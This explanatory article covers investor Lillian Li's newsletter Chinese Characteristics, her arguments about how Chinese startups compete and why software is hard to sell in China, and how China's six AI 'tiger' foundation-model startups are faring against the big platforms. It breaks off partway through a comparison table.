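# Lillian Li's Chinese Characteristics and China's AI startups: Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and the other "tigers"

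## Who is Lillian Li, and did the newsletter cover the AI startups?

Lillian Li is an investor who wrote *Chinese Characteristics*, an English-language newsletter about the Chinese technology industry, from 2020 to the end of 2022. She explained to readers outside China how the country's internet companies make money and why their products look the way they do. The press uses the name "AI tigers" for six Chinese startups that build foundation models: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The main kind is the large language model, which is used in chatbots.

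Li's available writing is about internet and software companies. Searches turn up no post of hers on any of the six AI startups, and no later article or interview in which she names one. This is mostly because four of the six started after the newsletter's last issue on record. Li did argue at length about how Chinese startups compete and raise money, and about why software is hard to sell in China, but she is not known to have applied those arguments to the AI companies.

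### From venture capital to a newsletter

Li comes from Qingdao, in eastern China, and has spent most of her life in Europe. She studied economics at Cambridge and international development at the London School of Economics. According to her profile on The Org, a website of company staff charts, she had early jobs at the consultancy L.E.K. and the investment firm Beringea. She then worked for the venture capital firm Eight Roads Ventures and for Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Salesforce, where she helped set up the European operation. In 2016, while living in London, she co-founded Diversity VC, a non-profit that promotes diversity among venture capitalists.

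Li moved to China in 2020. She told The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, in May 2021 that she had been visiting about once a year and had watched ordinary people go from using cash to paying for everything by phone. As an investor, she was impressed by how quickly such a large population took up new products. The pandemic seems to have prompted her decision to move. She later told her readers that isolation had reminded her how little time people have, and that she had packed her belongings into two bags and left without knowing what she would do in China. She wrote the first issue of the newsletter from a quarantine room.

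### What the newsletter covered

Li thought English-language readers were getting a poor picture of Chinese technology. In a description still on Newsletterly's *Chinese Characteristics* page, she complained that information was scarce and that what there was came through "narratives that do not deliver reality". She offered a long free essay every two weeks, plus more posts for paying subscribers.

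The description sorts her posts from before 2022 into a few groups. Some profile Bilibili, the e-commerce groups Alibaba and Pinduoduo, and Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant Group. Others explain trends in consumer technology, such as the ways livestreamers earn money and community group buying, in which neighbours pool their orders. Broader essays discuss how an economy's starting conditions shape the technology companies that grow up in it. One heading covers cloud computing and SaaS (software as a service, which customers rent by subscription and the maker runs), and the post under it discusses why China has no massive SaaS companies.

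The newsletter dealt largely with China's big internet platforms, chiefly Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Meituan, and with the firms that compete with them for users.

Li told The Wire China that most English-language discussion of Chinese technology is really about the United States, and casts China as either behind and copying everything or ahead and about to crush everyone. She preferred to write for readers in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Colombia. When a Chinese product looked strange to her, she assumed she had missed something and looked for the business reason.

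Bilibili was one of Li's first cases. When she arrived in China and wanted the local equivalent of YouTube, people pointed her to Bilibili. But it earned money from mobile games, premium content and shopping as well as advertising, and the app also had articles, comics and anime merchandise. Li explained this confusing mix by saying that Bilibili wanted to be where young people go for any kind of entertainment, and to keep them in the app for as long as possible. She described Chinese companies of this kind as trying to "own the user", whereas a Western company would usually sell one service and do it well.

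She was also interested in how the companies dealt with the state. Her example was Didi, the ride-hailing company. Chinese cities had many unlicensed taxis that local regulators were supposed to control but mostly did not. Didi displaced these taxis with a centralised service that officials could monitor, and Li thought this made the company a better institution for the job than the one it replaced. She called the relationship between the government and the big technology companies symbiotic, though still full of conflict. Li read Alibaba's recent $2.8 billion antitrust fine as a warning to the other companies, since the government could have taken far more.

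AI comes up only briefly in the interview. Asked where Chinese technology companies would go next, Li said the state's five-year plans favoured "deep tech", and gave hardware, semiconductors, cloud computing and AI as examples. She named no AI company, though there were some to write about by then. In 2017, Chinese AI startups took nearly half of all the money invested in AI startups, according to The Wire China's profile of Kai-Fu Lee, the computer scientist and investor who leads 01.AI. Li chose instead to write about products that hundreds of millions of people already used.

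### "The next chapter" and the last issues

The turning point for the newsletter was *The next chapter*, a post in which Li told subscribers that she would join the private company team at Baillie Gifford, an investment firm based in Edinburgh, in mid-July. She gave no year, but The Org dates the job from July 2022. Moyle (2026) gives a consistent but less exact date in *Baillie Gifford American*, a review of one of the firm's funds for the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown. Since Li also promised to be back in September after a two-month break, she probably published the post in June or early July of 2022.

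Her reasons were partly personal. She admitted that writing alone had been one of the most stressful periods of her life, and she missed talking to founders and backing them. She had considered starting her own fund but gave up the idea because of Chinese regulation.

Li planned to close the paid version, refund subscribers, and continue the free issues every two weeks. She would no longer make predictions about particular companies or industries, which she blamed on compliance rules, and she would not publish confidential information or speak for her employer. So even if *Chinese Characteristics* had continued into 2023, she could not have used it to forecast which of the AI startups would win. The purpose of her new job, as she put it, was to find "the best founders in China and beyond", so any opinion she formed of a Chinese startup in that role would have gone to her colleagues first.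 It is unknown whether she ever looked at any of the six.

Li did not keep to the fortnightly schedule after taking the new job. The newsletter directory Reletter lists only three issues after the announcement. Li wrote the first, *The mental models of Chinese tech*, from another quarantine room. She opened the second, *A future history of China in the 2020s*, by apologising for announcing a comeback and then vanishing for a month. In the third, a review of the year dated 31 December 2022, she promised more reflections the following week. Reletter lists nothing later, and Newsletterly marks the newsletter as inactive. The Org gives its end date as June 2022, which overlooks these three issues. Li seems never to have formally closed it.

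### The AI startups arrive

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a month before that last issue. Most of the companies the press now groups together came out of the rush that followed.

The group's name is even more recent. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote of four AI tigers: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and Baichuan. By January 2025 the Chinese business publication Caixin was counting six, having added StepFun and 01.AI. The label comes from journalists and has no fixed membership, and other outlets don't use it. The Wire China (2025), for example, profiled Moonshot in a series on "AI unicorns", the investors' term for private startups worth more than a billion dollars.

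| Date | Li and the newsletter | The AI startups |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | Zhipu starts |
| 2020 | Li moves to China and begins *Chinese Characteristics* | |
| Around the end of 2021 | | MiniMax starts |
| July 2022 | Li joins Baillie Gifford | |
| 31 December 2022 | Last listed issue | |
| 2023 | | Moonshot, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI start |
| 2024 | | Press reports speak of four "AI tigers" |
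| January 2025 | | The count reaches six |

These companies differ from the ones Li profiled. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Google and Meta, and wrote research papers with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI scientists. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, was one of his mentors. The companies' main product is the model itself, and they often give it away. The Wire China says Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun all make "open-source" models. "Open-weight" is more exact, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, subject to a licence, but the developer may keep the training data and methods private. Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, as Fortune (2026) reports, and their accounts, which Li did not have in 2022, are now public.

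The dates rule out coverage of Moonshot, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI in the newsletter's listed run, but not of Zhipu, which is older than the newsletter, or MiniMax, which overlapped with it by about a year. Reletter counts 96 issues, while Li's description names about a dozen posts, all from before 2022. Some of the rest were for paying subscribers only, and Li writes in the description that she will not make old premium posts available or answer emails asking for them. A passing mention of Zhipu in a paid post from 2021 is therefore possible, but outsiders can't easily check. A full profile is less likely, because Li listed the companies and themes she wanted new readers to know about, and neither Zhipu nor AI was among them.

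### What Li has said about AI since

Li is still at Baillie Gifford, but her work has moved towards American shares. Moyle notes that she became a co-manager of the firm's American fund in January 2026. The fund holds between 30 and 50 companies, including Nvidia and Shopify. Moyle also lists Eight Roads Ventures and Salesforce Ventures as her earlier employers, so she is clearly the same person who wrote the newsletter.

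Li's employer, Baillie Gifford, announced an investment in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, in September 2025. The firm's *Anthropic* (2025) gives its reasons, including how quickly software developers adopted Anthropic's coding product. The investment was the firm's decision and doesn't show what Li thinks of Anthropic, let alone of its Chinese competitors.

Li discussed AI in Portfolio Adviser's *Baillie Gifford's Li and James*, an undated interview for professional investors that she gave with her colleague Ben James. She was answering people who ask where the revenue from AI is. She said most large companies have data scattered across many systems and must make it usable before AI can help them much. They therefore spend first on cloud and data-infrastructure providers, and nobody labels that AI spending. Companies that were digital from the start already see gains,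 such as a larger share of site visitors buying something, but they book the result as advertising revenue. She thought it was far too early to call AI a bubble, but said the shares of some companies tied to data-centre spending had risen well beyond their fundamentals and that the fund did not own them.

All of this concerns companies that use AI or supply the equipment for it, from the viewpoint of someone who buys American shares. Li mentions none of the six startups and does not discuss China. James comes closest to discussing the contest between AI startups and large platforms. Explaining why the fund likes the hyperscalers, the American companies that run the biggest cloud data centres, he said that they would cope if they stopped their capital spending tomorrow: "They have the assets, the models and the distribution."

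## What did Li say decides which Chinese startups survive?

In her essays and interviews from 2020 and 2021, Li described markets where many similar companies fight until one or two remain. She never set out a single rule for which ones survive, but the survivors in her examples usually had a lot of money, help from a large platform and a way to keep their users. In her account, having the idea first helps little because rivals copy it within weeks.

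### The battle royale

In *Battle Royale, Time Machine Management and Why We Should Copy More*, one of her newsletter's early essays, Li called the Chinese market a battle royale, a fight among many that ends when one is left. The technology writer Eugene Wei had compared surviving in Chinese technology to climbing out of the prison pit in the film *The Dark Knight Rises*. Li thought the pit was easier, since the climber gets a safety rope and doesn't have to kill everyone else.

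Her main example is the rush to copy Groupon, an American website that sold discount vouchers for local shops and restaurants. At the peak, in 2010 and 2011, over 100 Chinese clones competed. Almost all of them ran out of money and failed. Meituan became the sole survivor only by merging with Dianping, a restaurant-review service. Later contests were similar. Most of the apps in the livestreaming war of 2016 shut down or were sold. During Didi's fight with Uber, one Didi programmer worked so long that they needed surgery to remove their contact lenses.

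Li offered six possible causes:

- Founders are quick to copy an attractive new business model.
- The prize for winning in China is too attractive to pass up.
- A lot of "hot money" is looking for somewhere to go.
- Venture capitalists who focus on China prefer one kind of mistake to another.
- The history of Chinese startups, and of modern China, makes wild underdog stories believable.
- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu love to fight each other through startups they fund.

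Her wording of the fourth is confusing. She says the investors would rather commit type II errors than type I errors. In statistics a type I error is a false alarm and a type II error is a miss, so this would usually mean they would rather miss a good company than back a bad one, which would leave fewer startups with money. Li presumably meant the reverse, that they would rather waste money on a bad company than miss the winner, which helps explain a crowded market.

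Li did not choose among the six. She wrote that it could be all of them or something else, and promised to tell readers as she found out. Her examples are all famous fights, so they can't show that every new Chinese industry goes through one.

If the pattern carried over to a new capital-intensive industry, many similar companies would probably start at about the same time, spend heavily, and then mostly close, merge or sell. This is an inference from Li's examples, not a forecast she made. High costs might change the pattern, because a voucher website is cheap to start, while an industry with an expensive product may have only a handful of entrants from the beginning.

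### How the platforms take sides

Li said more about the sixth cause in *The Meituan Bear Case (with Lillian Li)* (2021), an episode of the business podcast Acquired. She said Tencent would be very happy to invest in ten companies in the same field so that it doesn't miss the one that takes off. Afterwards it may suggest that they merge and create a monopoly. At the time it was trying to combine Huya and DouYu, two livestreaming platforms in which it had large stakes. Some founders therefore wonder how much they matter to Tencent, while others are glad that it invests and leaves them alone. She called Alibaba "a bit more faithful" because it will probably bet on only one company in a field, but it wants a closer working relationship.

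Tencent can also send users to the companies it backs through its messaging app, WeChat. Li called Tencent a traffic giver and Alibaba a traffic taker. People complete purchases on Alibaba's shopping sites, so Alibaba hopes its investments will bring it more shoppers. In *Owning the funnel*, Li attributed the tendency of Alibaba's acquisitions to languish and Tencent's investments to thrive to this difference and to the difficulty of integrating an acquired company.

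Meituan's merger with Dianping shows how much a backer can matter. Alibaba had invested in Meituan, and Tencent in Dianping. In the version Li had heard, Tencent was giving Dianping traffic and favourable terms on WeChat Pay, so Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, asked Alibaba what it would do for him, and it offered little. Afraid that his rivals would crush him, Wang asked the investor Neil Shen to introduce him to Tencent. After the merger, Alibaba sold its Meituan shares at a steep discount and bought Ele.me, a competing food-delivery company. Li warned that this was rumour and that nobody would ever really know the truth. If it is roughly right, Meituan owed its survival in the group-buying war partly to switching its backer from Alibaba to Tencent.

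Tencent holds similar contests among its own staff, called *sai ma*, or horse racing. Li says that when Tencent wants a new product, it gives several teams the same brief and has their products compete. It pays bonuses to the winning team and disbands the losing teams. Her examples are WeChat and a mobile version of the game *League of Legends*. A startup in a field that interests Tencent may therefore compete with several Tencent teams as well as several companies Tencent has funded.

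This suggests that in a new industry, the platforms would back several startups and also build their own products. A platform's investment would then be weak evidence that it expected that startup to win. Shareholders would probably also push some of the startups to merge, though perhaps less than before. Li thought in 2021 that antitrust pressure would make Tencent more careful about looking like a monopoly.

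### Time machine management

Investors also influence which companies get started. While researching the essay, Li kept coming across the phrase "time machine management", which the Japanese investment company SoftBank used in its annual report for 2000. SoftBank had invested early in Yahoo!, the American web portal, and had then worked with it to launch the same business in Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Institutional Investor's *Son Rise Son Set* similarly describes the strategy of SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, as finding the best new internet business models in the United States and importing them to Japan.

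The time machine is a metaphor for the lag between countries. If the American internet is some years ahead, an investor elsewhere can see which businesses worked there and fund the local version. Venture capitalists call this a "de-risked business model". By Li's figures, SoftBank's stake in Alibaba returned $60 billion on a $20 million initial investment. She thought this return legitimized waves of startups modeled on American ones. In China the approach became known as Copy to China.

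Li was not sure how much the theory had proved. SoftBank's strategy went "pretty well for one investment", but one enormous return can't show that a method reliably picks winners. She also suspected that the theory was self-fulfilling, because founders knew what investors were looking for, and resembling an American company may have been the most effective way to seem safe. She had heard of venture capitalists in both Europe and China asking founders to name their American equivalent, and she wondered how many original Chinese startups had gone without money as a result. But she allowed for a kinder explanation, that there are only so many human needs and business models, so somebody somewhere should already have made most of them work.

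Li does not say so, but one would expect Chinese investors in a new industry to start funding startups soon after an American company showed that people wanted the product, and to favour founders who could point to that company as their model. Li also does not say that this method depends on the American business having proved itself. In a young, expensive industry, that business may still be losing money, so the investor would be backing a copy of an unproven business.

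### Copy, localise, combine

Li also defended copying. She argued in the same essay that a startup saves its investors and staff time and money by taking features from competitors, who have already done the market research and product design. Users also find the product easier to learn because they know the features from elsewhere. Wei had quoted a Chinese executive who said that a competitor who fails to copy a successful feature within two weeks must be incompetent. Li repeated the story on Acquired and said there was no shame in copying.

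More broadly, Li argued that copying is the first stage of innovation. She borrowed from Kirby Ferguson, who said in a TED talk that people create by copying, transforming and combining, and proposed that developing economies copy, localise, then combine. She pointed out that the United States refused to protect foreigners' copyrights until 1891, and that nineteenth-century German manufacturers mass-produced goods with a false "made in England" label.

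WeChat is her main Chinese example. Li traced its chat function to the messaging app Kik, its wallet to Alipay, its mini apps (small programs that run inside WeChat) to Apple's App Store, and its Moments feed to Facebook posts. Tencent started with copies, changed them and combined them in one app, which she considered incredibly innovative. She added that Western companies had begun to copy Chinese ones, with Pinduoduo and TikTok as the new models.

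This defence covers the benefits to the copier but leaves out the effect on the company that gets copied. If rivals can reproduce a feature in two weeks, the startup that paid to invent it has two weeks to earn the money back. A large platform can copy the feature and offer it at once to hundreds of millions of people. The Wire China's *China's Innovation Renovation* describes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as an oligarchy that suppressed and swallowed new startups. Founders might sensibly avoid anything new that is expensive to develop. The WeChat example doesn't help them much, because Tencent was already a large company with a large audience when it copied Kik.

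Li's partial answer is that copying is "necessary but not sufficient" for innovation, so she wouldn't count a company that only copies as a success. Meituan is also better evidence for her view than WeChat, because it was a startup. Oster and Zhang report in *A Chinese Startup's Big Ambition* that in eight years it went from a Groupon clone to a one-of-a-kind marketplace for services, valued at $30 billion. But over 100 other companies had also copied Groupon, and nearly all of them died, so copying can't explain why Meituan survived. Li's argument is a better explanation of how Chinese products improve than of which companies survive.

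Li's argument would imply that products in a new industry quickly become alike, which makes it hard to charge extra for being slightly ahead. The more the original costs to develop, the more latecomers gain from copying it and the more the pioneer loses. Novelty would come in the later stages, when companies adapt a product to Chinese users and combine it with payments, shopping or entertainment. Li did not write down these implications herself.

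### Owning the user

In *Owning the funnel*, Li wrote that where hundreds of competitors spring up overnight, features become commodities as soon as someone makes them. She thought the closest thing to a moat, or lasting defence against rivals, was "owning the user". She gave Bilibili as an example, and later explained why Chinese companies had to work this way.

Part of the reason is the market they grew up in. Li told Acquired that Chinese technology took off with the smartphone, when there were few established companies to compete with, so a new app could expand in almost any direction. Going abroad was harder, so these companies had to grow by selling more things to the same people. Winning each new customer was also expensive. Li asked the hosts to imagine bidding for the same advertising keywords against "thousands" of Groupon-style competitors, a far higher number than she gave in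 her essay.

Tencent made it harder for startups to reach customers. People spend most of their time on WeChat, but it carries few adverts, and for a period it blocked links to apps in which Tencent had no stake. A Western startup can do fairly well by buying adverts from Google and Facebook, but Li said a Chinese one has to spread its money across WeChat, Alibaba, Pinduoduo, Meituan, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Kuaishou and Douyin, often to reach the same customer.

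The "funnel" in the essay's title is the path from hearing about a product to receiving it. Li divides it into four stages:

1. Awareness: the customer learns that the product exists.
2. Consideration: the customer compares it with others.
3. Conversion: the customer pays.
4. Fulfilment: the company delivers the product and deals with any problems.

Each platform starts from its strongest stage of the funnel and tries to add the others. Moving down the funnel is easier than moving up, because people go from browsing to buying and seldom the reverse. Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, was moving down when Li spoke to Acquired. It would show a user a video about a good hotpot restaurant nearby and end with a link to a discount coupon, which put it in competition with Dianping.

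This protection may not be very strong. Li wrote that every consumer app had become a super-app, meaning one app that does nearly everything, but Freeman Ding argues in The Low Down's *From Dianping to RedNote* that only WeChat fits the label. A rival with enough money can also apparently attract an established app's users. Li told The Wire China that Chinese consumers will try a new platform if the subsidies are large enough, and that the big companies worry about how long they can keep their users.

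By this logic, startups in a new industry would spend heavily on advertising and their own apps, even if their main strength was the underlying technology, while the platforms could add the new product to apps people already open every day. AI Proem's *How to understand China's LLMs as a business* raises the same concern about Chinese AI companies with the question "Who owns the user relationship?" A startup could try to avoid competing with the platforms for users by selling to businesses, but Li thought Chinese businesses were reluctant to pay for software.

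### Platforms as institutions

In Sinica Podcast's *The parallel world of Chinese tech, with Lillian Li* (2021), Li discussed how the winning technology platforms have become institutions and how differently the United States and China have responded. By institutions she meant companies that do the state's work, as Didi did with the taxis. Payment platforms are another example. She told The Wire China that a business that isn't on Alipay or WeChat Pay probably can't trade at all.

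The scholar Lizhi Liu reached a similar view of online shopping. Buyers can't inspect goods before they pay, so someone has to enforce contracts and settle disputes, and the Chinese state was doing little of either. In China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, Liu says private technology companies developed these institutions first and calls the arrangement "institutional outsourcing".

A company that does this kind of work is hard to replace, but the state also watches it closely. Li told Acquired that regulators typically let companies innovate, then step in quickly if they see harm to the wider economy. The government outlawed peer-to-peer lending after much of it turned out to resemble a Ponzi scheme. In early 2021 the market regulator fined five community group-buying companies for selling below market prices. Li thought officials and consumers had both learned that when a platform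 subsidises everything, existing sellers disappear and customers are left with no alternative. She expected the state to limit Tencent's growth without gutting the company, partly because Tencent was useful to the government, including in censorship.

According to Li, the government had also told technology companies in December 2020 to think more about semiconductors and AI software and less about taking grocery sellers' livelihoods. Regulators might therefore tolerate losses and price wars for longer in an industry the state wants, and step in once the harm became visible. A large platform would probably survive that intervention, as Li expected Tencent to. A startup would have less protection unless officials had come to depend on it too. These inferences go beyond what Li said about AI in that interview, which was only that the government preferred it to groceries.

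## Why did Li think Chinese companies were hard to sell software to?

Li thought small Chinese companies were hard to sell to because they had cheap labour, little spare cash and a habit of using pirated software. Large ones could pay, but they distrusted the public cloud and wanted vendors to rebuild the software around the way they already worked. She expected these obstacles to shrink. Some have shrunk for companies that sell AI models, since big Chinese technology firms now pay to use models over the internet. But state-owned companies and many private ones still want everything on their own machines.

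### The missing giants

Li had spent much of her time in venture capital on SaaS, and when she moved back to China she wondered where its SaaS giants were. In a September 2020 article for the technology news site TechNode, she pointed out that China had counterparts to Amazon, Facebook and Google, but none to Salesforce, Adobe or ServiceNow.

Li compared the 20 largest technology companies by market value in the United States and in China. Eleven of the American companies were enterprise companies, which sell mainly to other businesses, and they made up 40% of the list's total value. Six of the Chinese companies were, but they were tiny next to Alibaba and Tencent and made up only 3% of the value. None of the six was a SaaS company. Li also checked the 20 most valuable private startups and found no SaaS giants there either. She cited estimates that put the whole Chinese SaaS market at between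 $3.7 billion and $6 billion in 2019, less than 6% of the world total.

The large platforms did make business software, such as Alibaba's DingTalk, ByteDance's Lark and Tencent's WeChat Work. Li thought they mainly used it to attract users and lock them into the parent company's other services. She was glad that the platforms were showing companies how useful software can be, but worried that they were also teaching companies to expect it for free.

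### Why companies didn't buy

Li started with small and medium-sized companies, which she said accounted for roughly 60% of China's output. Because labour had been cheap, they could still do most tasks by hand and rarely automated anything. Most had too little cash for a big upgrade. Those that could afford one had lived through the 2000s, when pirated copies were everywhere, and saw little reason to pay for software.

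This hurt SaaS startups, which in the United States and Europe usually get their early growth by selling to mid-sized companies with money to spend. Li thought China had too few of these customers, so many startups there had to begin with the largest and most demanding companies.

Those companies were willing to pay for software, but moving to the cloud was hard for them. Li cited a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that Chinese companies typically had less advanced technology and had to create much of the hardware and software needed for the move. Cloud providers therefore couldn't promise them savings in the first few years. Many also worried about the stability and security of a public cloud, where customers share the provider's machines. Most chose a private cloud, which serves one organisation, or a mix of the two.

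They also wanted customised products. Li imagined three factories in the same industry that each want software to monitor a production line. Each expects the software to follow its own way of checking quality. One also wants to bring over an old in-house system, and another wants charts in its brand's style, though the vendor doesn't make charts. The vendor can do this work and get paid, but can't reuse much of it for the next customer. Or it can build features for everyone and risk selling nothing. SaaS companies have this problem in every country, but Li called China an extreme case. Investors complained to her that many Chinese SaaS companies were really IT consultancies.

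She was less worried about other obstacles, such as companies' preference for building their own software and the shortage of people who knew how to expand a SaaS business. She saw these as signs of a young market.

Buyers and sellers may not have meant the same thing by "SaaS". In Analyse Asia's podcast interview *Why Cloud Computing & SAAS are different in China with Lillian Li*, Li said that people in China usually associate the term with a type of software architecture, not with recurring payments. A customer could therefore want SaaS and still expect to pay once. She added that they take cloud computing to mean "cloud adoption" rather than "using a last platform". "Last platform" is probably a transcription error for "PaaS platform", a set of online tools on which customers build their own software.

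### What Li expected to change

Li was fairly hopeful. China's working-age population was shrinking relative to the rest, so she expected labour to become more expensive and automation more attractive. The pandemic had pushed companies towards remote work and the cloud, and the government was promoting the cloud too. Investors who had preferred consumer businesses were beginning to look at enterprise software. She saw a sign of things to come in the stock market listing of Agora, which sells live audio and video tools to developers and was then worth $4 billion.

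She still thought the products needed work. Lark, for example, had a huge number of features but none that delighted people. Many Chinese products looked to her like imitations of successful Western startups, made without regard for how Chinese companies work.

### Joshua Wu's view

In December 2020, Li interviewed Joshua Wu of GGV, a venture capital firm that invested in Chinese business software. She asked him whether China was at an earlier stage than the West or different in some lasting way, and he thought it was both.

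He thought the public sector was the lasting difference. It dominated spending on software, and its preferences limited how far vendors could standardise their products or run them entirely in the cloud. He predicted that pure SaaS, with a public cloud and recurring payments, would "never dominate in China". Li had been more optimistic in her own article, arguing that Western startups had shown the obstacles could be overcome with time.

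Wu also estimated that an enterprise buyer would pay at most about RMB 100,000 (around $15,000) a year for SaaS, because a typical white-collar worker earned that much. If the software cost more, the company would hire an employee instead.

Finding customers was the biggest challenge, he said. A company that kept losing track of job applicants wouldn't search for recruitment software, because it didn't think of this as a software problem. Only technology companies saw such problems as software problems, and they were a minority. The largest customers had big budgets but preferred to buy a licence rather than make recurring payments, and they wanted help with everything from installation to configuration. Startups struggled to serve them at a profit.

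But Wu didn't think Chinese companies resisted change. Private ones would adopt new software quickly if they saw a high return. Even public organisations changed their main decision-makers every two or three years, and a new one would often bring in a new system. He therefore advised startups to solve a specialised problem well before trying to sell to everyone. He thought private companies' distrust of the public cloud would fade.

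### How Chinese organisations buy AI models

AI companies can sell a model in two main ways. They can install it on-premises, meaning on the customer's own computers, or sell access through an API, which lets the customer's software use a model on the provider's computers. API customers usually pay by the token, a small piece of text. On-premises installation resembles the licences that Wu's large customers wanted, and API access is closer to SaaS.

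The public sector is again a very large buyer. Jiang (2024) counted 81 public contracts awarded for large language models in the first half of 2024, up from one a year earlier. State-owned enterprises launched 931 AI procurement projects in 2024, up from 92 in 2023, according to Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar*. The 551 projects with a published price were worth RMB 3.22 billion, 49.8% of the overall market. They averaged nearly RMB 6 million each, far above Wu's ceiling for SaaS, although a project may include a lot of installation work. Sinolytics' *Chinese AI* (2025) attributes the state-owned companies' lead in adoption to strong finances and government policy.

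Zixuan Li, who runs Zhipu's API services, said in AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu* that large companies, including state-owned ones, prefer on-premises installation, and that some forbid any data from leaving their servers. When the interviewer compared this to the SaaS era, Zixuan Li agreed that "nothing changed", and he expected the pattern to continue. But he said that nine of the ten largest Chinese technology or social media companies used Zhipu's API.

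Private companies outside that group may be as cautious as the state-owned ones. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* reports conversations held over a month in China in 2026 with AI founders and people in cloud companies and the public sector. Nearly all of them said their companies generally prohibited putting private data into any cloud AI system, Chinese or American. A manager at a cloud company said that contracts often go unenforced and that everyone knows data leaks. These conversations are weaker evidence than a survey, but they suggest that the distrust Wu expected to fade is still common.

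Zhipu has responded with a "no data retention" option. It promises not to store a customer's inputs or the model's answers after processing a request, according to China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). This may satisfy a company that fears Zhipu will train on its data, but it doesn't help one that won't let its data leave its premises.

### The case that AI has changed the market

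Zhipu's accounts are the best evidence for a change. In the first half of 2025, on-premises work brought in 84.8% of its revenue and the API 15.2%. The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (Zhipu, 2026) puts the shares a year later at 13.5% and 86.5%. Zhipu also says some on-premises customers have moved to the API. The shift came within months of Zixuan Li's remark that nothing had changed.

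Coding is the main reason for the growth. It meets Wu's condition that the customer must see a clear return, because buyers can check whether the code runs and quickly tell whether the model is worth the money. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by Chen (2026) in *AI应用升温！国产大模型抢滩“高价值”场景*, said customers in such fields also pay for correctness and for systems that keep working through long tasks.

AI might also raise Wu's price ceiling. SaaS usually helped an employee do a job, whereas a model that completes the whole task can replace some of the labour. A buyer who compares the model's price with a salary might pay more, though the limit would still be lower in China than in America because Chinese salaries are lower.

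Prices have in fact gone up. Li Mingming (2026), in *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*, reports that Zhipu raised its API prices three times in 2026, that MiniMax doubled its prices, and that Moonshot charges over three times as much for Kimi K3 as for the previous model. Use at Zhipu still grew more than fortyfold between January and August. When Zhipu, also called Knowledge Atlas, announced an earlier rise of 30%, it argued that the market was leaving its "blind price war" behind.

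### The case that it hasn't

Zhipu's accounts don't separate Chinese revenue from foreign revenue, so its new API customers could be largely abroad. After visiting an AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that text models earn little inside China and that foreign demand drives the growth. The exception was video generation, which Chinese consumers and businesses pay for. MiniMax, which publishes the split, earned 60.8% of its revenue overseas in the first half of 2026.

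Zhipu's on-premises revenue fell by only about a fifth, and its share of total revenue shrank mainly because API revenue grew so much. Zhipu says it scaled back some of this work by choice and that demand for it "will not disappear". Sales of general-purpose models for on-premises use fell by about RMB 80 million, while API revenue rose by nearly RMB 800 million. Customers who switched from on-premises models to the API can therefore explain only a small part of the rise, unless they spent far more after switching.

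The customisation problem Li described also remains. As part of its on-premises business, Zhipu builds agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) for large companies. The gross margin on agents, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 64.6% to 35.6% in a year, partly because Zhipu spent so much on development and delivery to meet customers' varied needs. Li Mingming reports that Moonshot has started a programme in which partners do the installation work at the customer's site. Both businesses resemble the ones that investors complained in 2020 were consultancies in disguise.

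Government customers can be worse. An AI founder in Shanghai told Sinocities that they "never pay on time" and keep asking for more work. Government customers may be easier for Zhipu than for its rivals. AI Proem heard that many of Zhipu's large domestic accounts are government projects, and that its co-founder Tang Jie, an older and well-known professor, has the standing to win them.

Free products also remain a problem. AI Proem describes Lark and DingTalk as free and Tencent Meeting, a video-calling service, as very cheap, and says ByteDance now gives away its chatbot, Doubao, in much the same way. The platforms have also competed on cloud computing prices. According to Tan's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud*, Alibaba cut its main cloud prices by 15% to 50% in 2023, its rivals followed within a month, and the same thing happened again in 2024. Like Li, Tan gives cheap labour as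 one reason Chinese companies spend so little on IT.

Open-weight models have made it even easier for Chinese companies to avoid paying for software. Li Jiaying (2025) reports in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* that by February 2025, Sinopec, PetroChina and four other large state energy and chemical companies had installed models from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, on private systems. Lillian Li blamed piracy for companies' reluctance to buy software, and open weights let them use a good model legally without paying its developer. The developer can still charge for installation and support, but SaaS companies wanted to avoid that kind of labour-intensive work.

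The price rises are the strongest evidence that something has changed, but they may not last. Wang Jingyu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Li Mingming that growing use after a price rise doesn't prove a company has pricing power. That power will be tested when computing is plentiful and competition is stronger. AI Proem found that demand for running models exceeded the supply of chips, so customers may be paying more for now because they have few alternatives.

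AI seems to have changed what some Chinese companies will pay for more than it has changed how most of them like to buy. The clearest domestic API customers are big technology companies, the only group that Wu said already saw its problems as software problems in 2020.

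## How have the six startups fared against the large platforms?

Four of the six startups still build general-purpose models. Zhipu and MiniMax are now public companies, Moonshot has filed to become one, and StepFun was preparing to do so in June 2026. Of the other two, Baichuan turned to healthcare and 01.AI stopped training very large models. The large platforms have far more money and users, but they haven't driven out the startups with the best models. It is less clear whether those startups can cover their own costs, since Zhipu and MiniMax each lost more than twice their revenue in the first half of 2026.

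None of this record comes from Li. It comes from company accounts and announcements, and from press reports.

The six began with similar ambitions. DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) describes them taking very different paths after the shock of DeepSeek, a rival outside the group.

| Company | Founder | Main backers | First strategy | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
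| Zhipu | Tang Jie (co-founder) | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan | Models installed for government and large companies | Listed; sells mostly through its API |
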